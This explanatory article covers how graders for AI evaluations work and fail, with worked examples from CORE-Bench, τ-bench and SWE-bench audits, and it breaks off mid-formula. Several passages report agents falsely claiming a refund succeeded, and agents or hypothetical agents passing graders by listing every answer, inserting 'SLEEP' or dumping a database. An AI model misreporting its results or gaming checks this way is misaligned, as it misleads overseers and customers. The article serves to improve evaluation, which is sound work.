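# Building trustworthy graders for AI evaluations, from exact matching to expert review

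## What a grader is and how grading methods are ranked

An AI evaluation gives a system tasks and scores the results. The grader is whatever does the scoring, which can be a line of code that compares two strings, a suite of software tests, a second AI model with a list of criteria, or a person who knows the subject. Published results usually show only a final percentage, which depends on the grader as well as the system being tested. Passing bad work raises the score, while failing good work lowers it.

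Most benchmarks have used simple graders. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, the text-producing AI systems behind chatbots, from research conferences between 2018 and 2024. Exact matching against a stored answer did at least part of the scoring in 81.3% of them, language models did some of it in 17.1%, and humans did some in 13.0%. Exact matching works much less well for agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools over many steps, than for quizzes, because an agent's work leaves more than one thing to check.

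### One refund and what there is to grade

Suppose a shop wants to know whether its customer-service agent handles refunds properly. A *task* is one test item with its success criteria. For example, a customer asks for $60 back on a broken kettle, and the agent should refund it under the shop's rules. Each attempt is a *trial*. Evaluators run several trials because agents behave differently from one attempt to the next; an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. The *transcript* is the full record of a trial, including tool calls. The *outcome* is the state the agent leaves behind, here the database entry that shows whether the shop paid the refund. These terms follow *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in January 2026.

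An agent's transcript can report success when the outcome is a failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer it had processed a $686 refund, while the database held no record of one. The study covers 9,876 transcripts from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Such false successes made up 44% to 52% of all failures where only the agent could act on the system, and 3% where the simulated customer could check it too. A grader that saw only the agent's closing message would have had no reason to fail the false-success trials.

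Checking only the database can miss rule violations. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents on phone calls, points out that a final snapshot cannot show whether the agent disclosed protected information or reached the right state through a prohibited action. For example, the kettle refund may be in the database even though the agent never verified who was asking. Anthropic advises developers to grade what an agent produced rather than the path it took, because a check for an exact sequence of tool calls will fail valid approaches that nobody foresaw. But its own sample refund task requires an identity check and caps the refund at $100, in addition to checking the database. The advice and the sample task are consistent if a grader checks the path only where the rules constrain it.

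A *reference answer* is a stored correct answer or solution against which the grader compares an output. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, often with points. People don't always distinguish the two. For example, *Building evals* (Albert, 2024), an early Anthropic tutorial, uses "golden answer" both for the number of legs on an animal and for a paragraph about what a good workout plan must contain, which is a rubric.

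### Code, model judges and people

Anthropic sorts graders into three families, summarized in the table. A model judge is a language model used as a grader, often called LLM-as-a-judge.

| Family | Typical methods | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | String comparison, software tests, static analysis, checks of the end state or of tool calls | Fast, cheap, repeatable, easy to debug | Fails valid answers in an unexpected form; little use for subjective qualities |
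| Model judge | Scoring against a rubric or reference answer, comparing two outputs, polling several judges | Copes with free-form output and nuance, at scale | Verdicts vary between runs; costs more than code; needs checking against human grades |
| Human | Expert review, crowd ratings, spot checks, A/B tests with users | The standard that the other families aim to match | Slow and expensive; experts can be hard to find |

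String comparison can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. If the reference answer for the refund is "The refund was processed", exact matching rejects "We have sent your money back", which is correct. A search for the words "refund" and "processed" accepts "The refund was not processed", which means the opposite. Text-similarity scores have the same problem. ROUGE-L, one of the options in OpenAI's *Graders*, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed. It gives the negated sentence 0.89 out of 1 and the correct paraphrase 0. Code does far better when it queries the database, because the entry there has a fixed form that doesn't depend on the agent's wording.

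A model judge can handle paraphrases, but how well it handles everything else has to be tested, and early advice was casual about this. Albert had Claude grade three of its own answers (a workout plan, a request to send an email, a Super Bowl result), got a score of two out of three, and concluded that the grader was highly accurate, though three answers are too few to establish that. OpenAI describes a better check, which is to collect answers that human experts have already ranked by quality and see whether the judge's scores reproduce the ranking. Anthropic also suggests practical measures such as letting the judge return "Unknown" when it lacks the evidence, and using a separate judge for each criterion instead of one for all of them.

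Human grades also need checking. Anthropic considers a task well written if two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict. If they would not, their disagreement adds noise to the score, whichever type of grader is used.

### From many checks to one score

The refund task might have a database check, an identity check and a rubric on tone, and their results have to be combined. Anthropic describes requiring a weighted score to reach a threshold, requiring every check to pass, or mixing the two approaches. It recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, because an agent that finds the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. OpenAI also prefers a smooth score when the grader's output is used for training, because a gradual rise shows which changes helped.

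On very hard tasks, partial credit can be the only way to tell systems apart. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software engineering tasks, four models earned full credit in only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs. With partial credit, their scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three.

An average treats a fatal mistake as one item among many, and *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges this danger in its own headline score. An agent that is polite, explains the policy, verifies the customer and then refunds the wrong person could satisfy most of a checklist. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* uses "blockers", essential criteria whose failure caps the whole score (at 0.60, for example), and "gates", preconditions that other credit cannot offset. *sudo L7* (2026), another coding benchmark, is stricter. An attempt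 passes only if it meets every criterion in the two most serious classes, and a partly met criterion counts as unmet.

*EverydayBench* (2026), which scores AI agents on everyday digital work, shows how much results depend on the rule applied to the grades. For the same outputs and grades, 53.86% of all runs pass with a pass mark of 75%, 31.72% with 85%, and 7.38% with 95%. Rankings change less, but one system, Qwen Code running the model GPT-6 Sol, is seventeenth by average score and eighth by pass rate. A shop deciding whether to deploy a refund agent should probably look at the pass rate at a strict mark, since an agent that replies sympathetically but doesn't refund the money hasn't done the task. A developer choosing between two early prototypes learns more from the average score.

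### What the published advice recommends

Anthropic has ranked grading methods in roughly the same order since 2024. Albert called code by far the best method wherever the task allows it, and human grading the most capable method but one to avoid if possible. The reason was that a developer writes the questions once but pays for grading on each of many runs. Anthropic's *Empirical performance evaluations*, an older documentation page, makes the same argument and suggests rewriting questions as multiple choice so that code can grade them.

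The current page, Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, tells developers to choose the fastest, most reliable and most scalable grading method. It puts code first and marks human grading "Avoid if possible". It recommends model judges for complex judgements, once the developer has tested their reliability. The page also keeps advice that goes back to Albert's tutorial, "Prioritize volume over quality", on the grounds that many questions with slightly weaker automated grading are better than a few that humans grade well. Its examples are mostly tasks that are easy to test in large numbers, such as labelling the sentiment of 1,000 tweets. Some of them date from June 2024, when the programmer Willison (2024) noted an earlier version of the page as new.

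The January 2026 guide still recommends deterministic graders (code that returns the same verdict every time) where possible, model judges where necessary, and human graders sparingly, for validation. Anthropic wants model judges checked against experts' grades, and does not take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts. It also says that 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures are enough to start with, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. This is in tension with the older advice to prefer "volume over quality", and both pages are current. They differ partly because the newer guide concerns agents, where a single trial can involve dozens of steps and a good task takes real work to write.

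OpenAI's guide describes similar grading methods: string checks, similarity scores, model judges and custom code. It covers the company's evaluation platform, which is scheduled to shut down on November 30, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page.

### Cost, judgement and validity

All these rankings combine the time or money each grade takes with how much judgement the grader has to exercise. The two usually rise together, which is why a single ranking from code to humans looks natural. A string comparison is low on both, and an expert's review is high on both. But a large software test suite may take longer to run than a model judge takes to read the code, even though running the tests involves no judgement. A model judge asked about tone exercises a good deal of judgement for very little money.

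Automated grading also still depends on human judgement, but most of it happens when the test is written. Someone decided that the kettle refund was due, which database field proves it, and that a refund to the wrong card does not count. Every later run reuses those decisions without further human effort, and repeats any oversight in them.

Neither scale measures validity, which is whether the grade reflects what one wants to know. Bean and colleagues use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for a claim about the ability in question. Of the articles they reviewed, 53.4% offered any evidence of it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of validity for agent benchmarks: *outcome validity*, which means that a passing grade shows the agent completed the task,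 and *task validity*, which means that completing the task requires the ability under test.

In a variant of the refund task, the rules forbid the refund, so the correct end state is an unchanged database. An accurate database check will then pass an agent that never replied to the customer. The flaw is in the task, not the check, because the task doesn't test what the shop cares about. A more expensive grader that checked the same thing would pass the silent agent too. Zhu and colleagues found this flaw in a well-known benchmark of airline tasks. Turning an open question into multiple choice raises a similar concern, since picking the right answer from four options is easier than producing it.

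### How a grader's errors change the score

Even a grader that asks the right question makes mistakes. A *false acceptance* is a pass for an output that is in fact bad. A *false rejection* is a fail for an output that is in fact good. *Sensitivity* is the share of good outputs that the grader passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad outputs that it fails. Estimating either one takes a set of outputs whose true quality is known, usually from careful human labels. *Youden's J*, a statistic from medical testing, combines them:

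J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that decides by coin toss or passes everything has a J of 0.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor substitute for J when one kind of output is rare. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two model judges on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% break a safety policy. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and passes 85% of the acceptable responses, for a J of 0.61. Judge B catches 57% and passes 92%, for a J of 0.49. Yet B has the higher accuracy, at 90% against 85%. A judge that passed every response would catch no violations and still have an accuracy of 91.7%, higher than either.

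Sensitivity and specificity together determine how a system's true success rate turns into the rate that the grader reports. Good outputs pass at the rate of the sensitivity, and bad ones slip through at a rate of one minus the specificity. So, on average:

observed pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

If a grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a system that is right 50% of the time scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. The weaker system looks better than it is and the stronger one looks worse, so a gap of 40 points shrinks to 24. Collot and colleagues derive the general rule that the observed gap equals the true gap multiplied by J, which is 0.6 here. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two error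 rates to find the true rate at which a grader switches from overstating to understating. This grader overstates any true rate below 75% and understates any above it. A system that gets everything wrong still scores 30%, and a flawless one scores 90%.

All-must-pass scoring prevents a high average from hiding a fatal flaw, but it requires a much more reliable grader on each criterion than partial credit does. Suppose a rubric has ten essential criteria, and a judge correctly recognises each one as met 95% of the time, with independent errors. A flawless output would score 95% on average under partial credit, but it would pass under the all-must-pass rule only about 60% of the time (0.95^10).

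A grader in real use can have a J of zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. The system's automated quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them, including problems with the contents of the cart and with whether the customer had confirmed the order. A model judge's written comments often mentioned such problems. The gate missed them partly because it didn't use the judge's quality scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The study covers one product at one company, but any gate that passes everything will have a 100% pass rate whether the agent is good or bad.

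### Whether volume makes up for quality

A larger test set reduces sampling noise, the variation due to which questions happened to be included, but it doesn't correct the grader's errors. If the grader above gives a score of 60% on 100 questions, the usual 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way. On 10,000 questions the margin is about 1 point, giving an interval from 59% to 61%, but the true rate is still 50%, so the score is still 10 points too high. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

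If a human grades without error, a random sample of 25 answers from the same system gives a typical error of 10 points, which is as good as this automated grader could manage with unlimited questions. Anthropic's advice specifies a "slightly" weaker signal, so a more accurate automated grader is a fairer test. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.95, a true rate of 90% appears as 86%, and it takes about 56 hand-graded answers to match that 4-point error. Real human graders also make mistakes, so matching the automated grader takes somewhat more hand-graded answers than these figures suggest. Still, when estimating how often a system is right, adding more automatically graded answers soon stops helping much.

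The advice works much better for deciding which of two versions is better. If the grader's error rates are the same for both versions, their order stays the same and only the gap between their scores shrinks. More questions can make up for the smaller gap. The number needed grows roughly with 1/J², so a grader with a J of 0.6 needs a little under three times as many questions as a perfect grader. If an automated grade costs a hundredth as much as a human one, the automated grader is still much cheaper overall. Most developers are comparing versions in this way when they rerun an evaluation after each change.

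A grader's error rates can reverse the ranking of two systems if they differ between the systems. Suppose system A is right 60% of the time and system B 55%. The grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both, but B's wrong answers are more persuasive, so the grader's specificity is 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B. A then scores 66% and B scores 72%. The worse system leads by 6 points, and adding more questions makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

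In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured differences of this kind on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions. Mistral Large, acting as judge, had a J of 0.38 on answers from one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 on answers from another, Gemma 3 12B. A second judge showed a similar split. The differences were much smaller on mathematics questions, so a judge that treats two systems alike in one subject may not do so in another. Fiedler also found that a statistical correction that assumed equal error rates could give a confident answer with the wrong sign. Checking whether the rates are equal requires hand-grading some answers from each system, so even a cheap evaluation needs some human grading.

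## Matching answers and checking end states: CORE-Bench and τ-bench

The cheapest graders compare an output with a reference answer. Suppose a question asks for a model's test accuracy, the reference answer is 0.915, and an agent writes "The test accuracy is 91.5%." Exact matching fails this correct answer. Developers usually fix that in steps:

1. *Pattern extraction* pulls the answer out of the sentence, for example by taking the last number in it, which gives "91.5%".
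2. *Normalisation* removes differences of form. For words, that means ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. Here it turns the percentage into 0.915.
3. *Numeric tolerance* accepts any number close enough to the reference, so 0.91499 passes too.

Each step depends on an assumption about how agents write. Taking the last number from "91.5%, up from 88.2%", for example, returns 88.2% instead of 91.5%. Zhu and colleagues point to the MATH dataset, whose grader assumes that an answer starts with "Answer:", and cite an analysis in which unstated format assumptions lowered measured performance by 5.3%. They advise developers to state the required format in the task, which makes ignoring it a real mistake by the agent.

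*Containment* is looser and passes any output that includes the reference answer somewhere. An agent can beat it by listing every possible answer.

Word-overlap scores give partial credit for shared words. Token F1, a common one for short answers, combines the share of the output's words that appear in the reference (precision) with the share of the reference's words that appear in the output (recall):

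F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference is "Marie Curie", the correct reply "It was Marie Curie who won that prize" has a precision of 2/8 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.4. The wrong answer "Pierre Curie" scores higher, at 0.5, because its precision and recall are both 1/2. The ROUGE scores, which date from 2004, apply the same idea to summaries. They include ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, and ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. Like ROUGE-L, both can score a negated sentence above a correct paraphrase.

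### CORE-Bench: from 42% to 95%

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents can reproduce published computations. Its questions cover the results of 90 papers with working code. At the hardest level, an agent gets a paper's code, data and README file, and has to install the software, run it and report values such as a test accuracy or the label of a line in a plot. It passes a task only if all its answers are right. The best agent in 2024 passed 21% of the hard tasks.

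The developers ran each paper's code three times by hand. The grader accepts a number if it falls inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should land 95% of the time:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of runs, s is their standard deviation, and t is 4.30 for three runs, so the interval extends about five standard deviations either way. If the runs give 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, any answer from 0.76 to 0.86 passes. If all three runs agree, s is zero and only that exact number passes. Only 17 of the 181 questions had answers that varied between runs, so the grader allowed wide margins on those and none on the rest. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reported "96.12" and failed because the expected answer was "96.124991…".

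Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, first scored 42% on the hard tasks, then 95% about a week later. Anthropic's guide attributes the rise to bug fixes and "a less constrained scaffold" (the software that gives a model tools and runs its steps), but doesn't separate their effects. A December 2025 post by the benchmark's developers, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, gives a breakdown. Replacing their own scaffold, CORE-Agent, with Anthropic's Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78% under the original grader, which accounts for about two thirds of the total rise. Correcting the grades raised it to 95%.

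The corrections affected nine of the 45 tasks. For eight of them, the developers read the agent's answers and marked them correct by hand. Some had failed over tiny floating-point differences, and others because the question was vague and the agent had read it in a different but valid way. The developers removed the ninth task because its code needed a dataset from a web address that no longer works.

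The scaffold's share of the rise is less certain than it looks. Its effect depends on the model. On the public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, the older Claude Opus 4.1 scores 51% with CORE-Agent and 42% with Claude Code. The benchmark's developers later released a repaired version, described in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). On that version, Opus 4.5 scores 82% with CORE-Agent and 90% with Claude Code. A quarter of the repaired version's 39 tasks are new, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones. But the gap between the two scaffolds has shrunk from 36 points to 8, and an 8-point gap is within the margin of error for so few tasks.

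### Which errors were in the grader

Nadgir and colleagues also reviewed transcripts from all 45 original tasks, with a language model flagging suspicious ones for people to read. They found 15 tasks with errors:

| Type of error | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | 7 | The reference is a rounded value from a figure, and the agent reports the unrounded value from a text file |
| Wording of the question | 3 | The question asks for accuracy on a test dataset without saying which one |
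| Unsolvable task | 4 | The data is no longer online |
| Wrong reference answer | 1 | The question asks for the highest value on an axis, and the stored answer is the lowest |

Their new grading script allows for floating-point differences at the edges of the interval, accepts unrounded numbers where the reference is rounded, and treats the logical value True and the word "True" as the same. Some questions now have several accepted answers, such as one about the colour of a line drawn in different colours in two plots.

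These changes do not obviously cover the "96.12" case, in which the agent rounded and the reference did not. The new tolerance, NumPy's default, allows a difference of about 0.001 for a number near 96, and 96.12 is 0.005 away from the reference. Whether it should pass depends on how much precision the task asked for. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) call a missing requirement of this kind *answer format ambiguity*, a category that also includes missing units and unclear scope. They warn that, besides causing correct solutions to fail, this ambiguity may encourage models to guess what the grader will accept.

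The grader also made errors in the agents' favour. Nadgir and colleagues found 20 tasks in which an agent could get the right answer without reproducing the paper. One question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the plotting software's default order of colours. Four tasks had both an error and a shortcut, so 31 of the 45 had some flaw. The December corrections focused on answers the grader had marked wrong. Rechecking only those answers can only raise a score, so a fair audit also samples answers marked correct.

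Most of these flaws did little harm while agents were weak. In 2024 many agents got stuck installing software and never reached an answer that the grader could wrongly reject. A grader that rejects a fifth of all correct answers lowers a true score of 21% by about 4 points, but one of 95% by 19 points. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, automated grading was good enough for roughly the first 80% of the benchmark, but people were needed to grade the rest.

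### τ-bench: comparing databases

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, grade customer-service agents with a database check like the one in the refund example. Their tasks simulate a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy and tools that read or change a database. For each task the developers stored the changes that a correct agent would make. The grader multiplies two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

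r = r_action × r_output

The grader sets r_action to 1 if the final database is identical to the one the stored changes produce. It sets r_output to 1 if a containment check finds every required piece of information in the agent's messages.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else in the database, and mentions "54.04" and "41.64" somewhere in the conversation. It can look up anything and phrase its replies in any way.

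This works only if each task has exactly one correct end state. Yao and colleagues therefore specify the customer's wishes closely, down to the payment method. They also ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected those it rarely or never solved. They acknowledge that the grader can miss broken rules, such as issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation.

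Checking for a single expected state also penalises solutions that the task's developer did not foresee. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, after it found a loophole in the airline's policy and produced a better result for the customer. The final database did not match the expected one. Anthropic makes the model and judges the solution from the customer's side, but an airline might not want an agent that looks for loopholes in its rules. Whether this was a false rejection depends on whether the agent should follow the policy's wording or its purpose, which the developer has to decide when writing the task.

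*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added telephone-support tasks in which the customer can act too, for example by switching off airplane mode. The grader for these tasks checks specific conditions, such as whether the customer's phone service is connected, instead of comparing whole databases. It therefore accepts any way of fixing the phone, including ones that nobody foresaw. But an agent could fix the phone and also make an unwanted change to the customer's account, which the grader won't detect unless someone has written a condition for it. Zhu and colleagues recommend that graders check both what should change and what should not.

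### Agents that do nothing and solutions known to be right

A developer can test a grader by giving it attempts whose correct grade is obvious. An agent that does nothing should normally fail, but it passes when the policy forbids what the customer wants, as in the variant of the refund task. Zhu and colleagues found that these impossible tasks make up 38% of τ-bench's airline set and 6% of its shop set, and that an agent returning only empty responses passed all of them. That agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024.

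An idle agent scores 38%, but real agents' scores are not necessarily inflated by that much. The GPT-4o agent scored lower than the idle one, so it must have failed some of the impossible tasks, probably by making changes it should have refused.

Zhu and colleagues also considered an agent that sends the customer the entire database. It passes another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of shop tasks, where the grader only searches the replies for text copied from the database.

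A *reference solution*, an output known to be right, tests for the opposite error. Anthropic recommends writing one for every task and confirming that it passes all the graders. τ²-bench builds both tests into its telephone tasks. Each task consists of commands that create a problem, commands that solve it, and conditions for success. The developers' software accepts a task only if the conditions hold after the solution has run and the problem persists until every step of the solution is complete, so an agent that does nothing fails. τ²-bench kept the original database comparison for the shop and airline tasks, so an idle agent still passes any of these tasks that expects an unchanged database and has no other check.

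A reference solution that follows the instructions exactly could have caught an error at METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. According to Anthropic, the instructions for several METR tasks were to optimise to a stated score, but the grader required agents to exceed it. If the stated score is 0.90, for example, an agent that stops at exactly 0.90 fails. Models like Claude lost points for following the instruction, while models that ignored the stated goal scored better. An error like this can change which model ranks first.

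Deliberately wrong attempts are also useful. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into websites. In one of its attacks, the agent works out what a database contains by making it pause and timing the replies. The grader searched the database's log for the pause command, SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even where the database would never execute it. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw overestimated performance by 32.5%.

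Graders that depend on the outside world need retesting. OSWorld, a test of computer use, relied on the layout of live websites to find the evidence it graded. When the sites changed, 13 of its 46 Chrome browser tasks broke, and one leading agent's score on those tasks was 28 points too low.

Obvious cases can't reveal every error, so somebody also has to read transcripts. Mohl and colleagues calculate how many. If a flaw affects a share f of transcripts and a reviewer notices it with probability q, the chance of finding nothing in n transcripts is

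(1 − f × q)^n

If a flaw appears in 5% of transcripts and a reviewer notices it 80% of the time, the chance of missing it entirely falls below 5% after about 75 transcripts. For an automated reviewer that detects it half the time, it takes about 120. A developer who reads ten transcripts and finds nothing wrong has learned fairly little, since even with an 80% detection rate they would miss such a flaw about two times in three.

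### Short answers and incomplete references

A reference solution shows that the grader accepts one right answer, but a question in everyday language can have many. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people check whether AI answers to general-knowledge questions were right, then compared those judgments with the graders' results. On 141 answers, exact matching accepted none of the 26 wrong ones but rejected 48 of the 115 right ones. Containment rejected only 19 right answers and accepted 2 wrong ones.

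A model judge can recognise a paraphrase, but if it is given only the reference answers, it has little basis for accepting a correct answer that they omit. Across 624 answers, this kind of judging produced 5 false acceptances and 66 false rejections, mostly because the references were incomplete. So a match with a reference is strong evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

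Such one-sided errors can mislead a developer even when every system faces the same grader. Feng and colleagues studied the choice between rules for assigning a confidence to each answer. They compared rules by Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the correct label (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. For rules a and b, the grader's errors shift the difference between the two scores, a minus b, by

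−2 × average of (p_a − p_b) × (s − Y)

where p_a and p_b are the confidences that the rules assign to an answer, s is the grader's label and Y is the true one. When the grader fails a right answer, s − Y is −1, and the shift favours whichever rule was less confident in that answer. In the pilot study, the rules that exact matching selected looked 0.239 better than the models' own stated confidence. With human labels they were 0.103 worse. A system using them would have withheld many correct answers. On new questions the loss was only 0.017, which could be chance.

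Their remedy, a grader called FactForm, gives the judge facts as well as references. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches from the question alone, and a second call condenses the results into a short note with sources. The answer being graded plays no part in the search, so a persuasive wrong answer cannot steer the evidence towards itself. The judge then fills in a fixed form, and a program turns the form into a score:

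- An answer that matches a reference gets full credit.
- For other answers the note usually decides, with 1 if it supports the answer and 0 if it contradicts it.
- If the note doesn't settle the matter, the judge's own knowledge counts for up to 0.75.
- A false statement about the very thing asked cuts the score to a quarter, even when the answer matches a reference.

The judge's overall estimate that the answer is right makes up the last 10% of the final score.

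Feng and colleagues tested FactForm on 998 new answers. People checked 400 of them against facts they looked up themselves, and could label 384 as right or wrong. For graders that give partial scores, the table shows the average credit they gave to wrong answers and the average they withheld from right ones. J is Youden's J, calculated from those figures.

| Grader | False acceptances | False rejections | J |
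|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% | 0.17 |
| Token F1 | 6.9% | 66.6% | 0.26 |
| Containment | 5.8% | 28.4% | 0.66 |
| Model judge with references, yes or no | 2.7% | 19.8% | 0.78 |
| FactForm | 7.3% | 8.2% | 0.85 |

Exact matching did even worse here than in the pilot, probably because many of the answers came from chatbots that reply in whole sentences. FactForm rejected less than half as many right answers as the plain judge but accepted more wrong ones. The retrieved facts explain only part of its advantage. FactForm still beat the plain judges without the note, because the form lets the judge use its own knowledge where the references don't match. Adding the note reduced false rejections from 11.5% to 8.2%.

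FactForm cost about $0.0034 per answer, against $0.0008 for a plain judge. It was more accurate on answers that the dataset's references marked wrong, about 30% of which were in fact right, but the plain yes-or-no judge did better on answers that the references marked right. When GPT-6.1 Terra was the judge instead, FactForm's average error was no lower than that of the plain judges. A mistaken note can also lead the judge to accept a wrong answer. For a developer with complete, current references, the extra cost may bring no benefit. The case for retrieval is strongest where the references are old or list only some of the right answers.

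## Hidden tests for code: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

Evaluators can grade a program by running it. A software test calls the code with chosen inputs and checks the results, so it can accept any solution that behaves correctly, and evaluators don't have to list every right answer in advance. But someone has to write the tests, and a test can check for more or less than the task asked for.

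SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, takes both its tasks and its tests from real software projects. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Each task pairs an *issue*, which is a user's bug report or request, with the *pull request* in which a developer later resolved it. The pull request contains the fix, known as the gold patch, and new tests for it. Grading works like this:

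1. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It doesn't see the tests.
2. The agent edits the code. Its changes are its patch.
3. The grader runs the *fail-to-pass* tests, which failed before the developer's fix and passed after it. They check whether the patch resolves the issue.
4. The grader also runs *pass-to-pass* tests, which passed both before and after the fix. These are regression tests, meaning that they check whether the patch broke something else.
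5. The agent passes the task only if every test passes.

Hiding the tests stops an agent from writing code to fit them, but the agent then has to infer from the issue everything they check. Developers wrote the tests to confirm one particular fix rather than to grade other solutions, often after a long discussion that the agent can't read.

### The 2024 screening

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they were missing something. The developers decided to retire the setting, so the hidden test requires a warning with exact wording, including the version in which the setting will disappear. Because the developers chose that wording in the pull request discussion, an agent has almost no chance of matching it.

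OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. Three developers reviewed each task and rated, from 0 to 3, how underspecified the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or more from any reviewer removed the task. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for a vague description and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the screening removed 68.3% in total. OpenAI picked 500 of the remaining tasks and released them as SWE-bench Verified.

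With the best available scaffold, GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, up from 16% on the original. Part of the rise came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening removed impossible ones. The two scores imply that GPT-4o had been passing very roughly 8% of the tasks the reviewers removed, so not all of them were impossible. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably overzealous and accepted this to be more confident in the tasks it kept.

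Both scales rated ways a task could be unfair to the agent. Reviewers could note in a free-text comment that the tests were too easy to satisfy, but they had no scale for rating this, so they mostly screened for false rejections.

### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

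| Finding | Share of the 138 problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| All with a material flaw | 59.4% | 82 |

A *narrow* test enforces an implementation detail that the task never specified. One example comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code that can also draw diagrams of a program's structure. A user filed an issue reporting that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes in the code that mark, for example, a value as text. The developer's fix included a new helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name, though the name doesn't appear in the issue. If an agent fixes the diagrams using a function with a different name, Python cannot load the test file, and the agent fails with an import error before any diagram is checked.

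A *wide* test checks behaviour that the task didn't ask for. An example comes from the mathematics library sympy, whose function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers x such that xⁿ and a given number a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For instance, 289 is 17 × 17, so 0⁵ and 289 both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17, but the function does not return 0. The developer's pull request fixed this and two other issues with the same function. The task description contains only the first issue, but the hidden tests cover all three. Models often fixed the missing root correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

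### From 59% of the failures to 16% of the benchmark

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a strong model kept failing them, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of all 500. The true share could be higher, since the audit didn't cover the other 362.

Flaws of this kind concentrate among the unsolved tasks because they cause failures that no amount of skill prevents. Suppose a share f of tasks is so flawed that correct solutions always fail, and a model solves a share p of the fair tasks. Then the flawed share of its failures is

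f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p))

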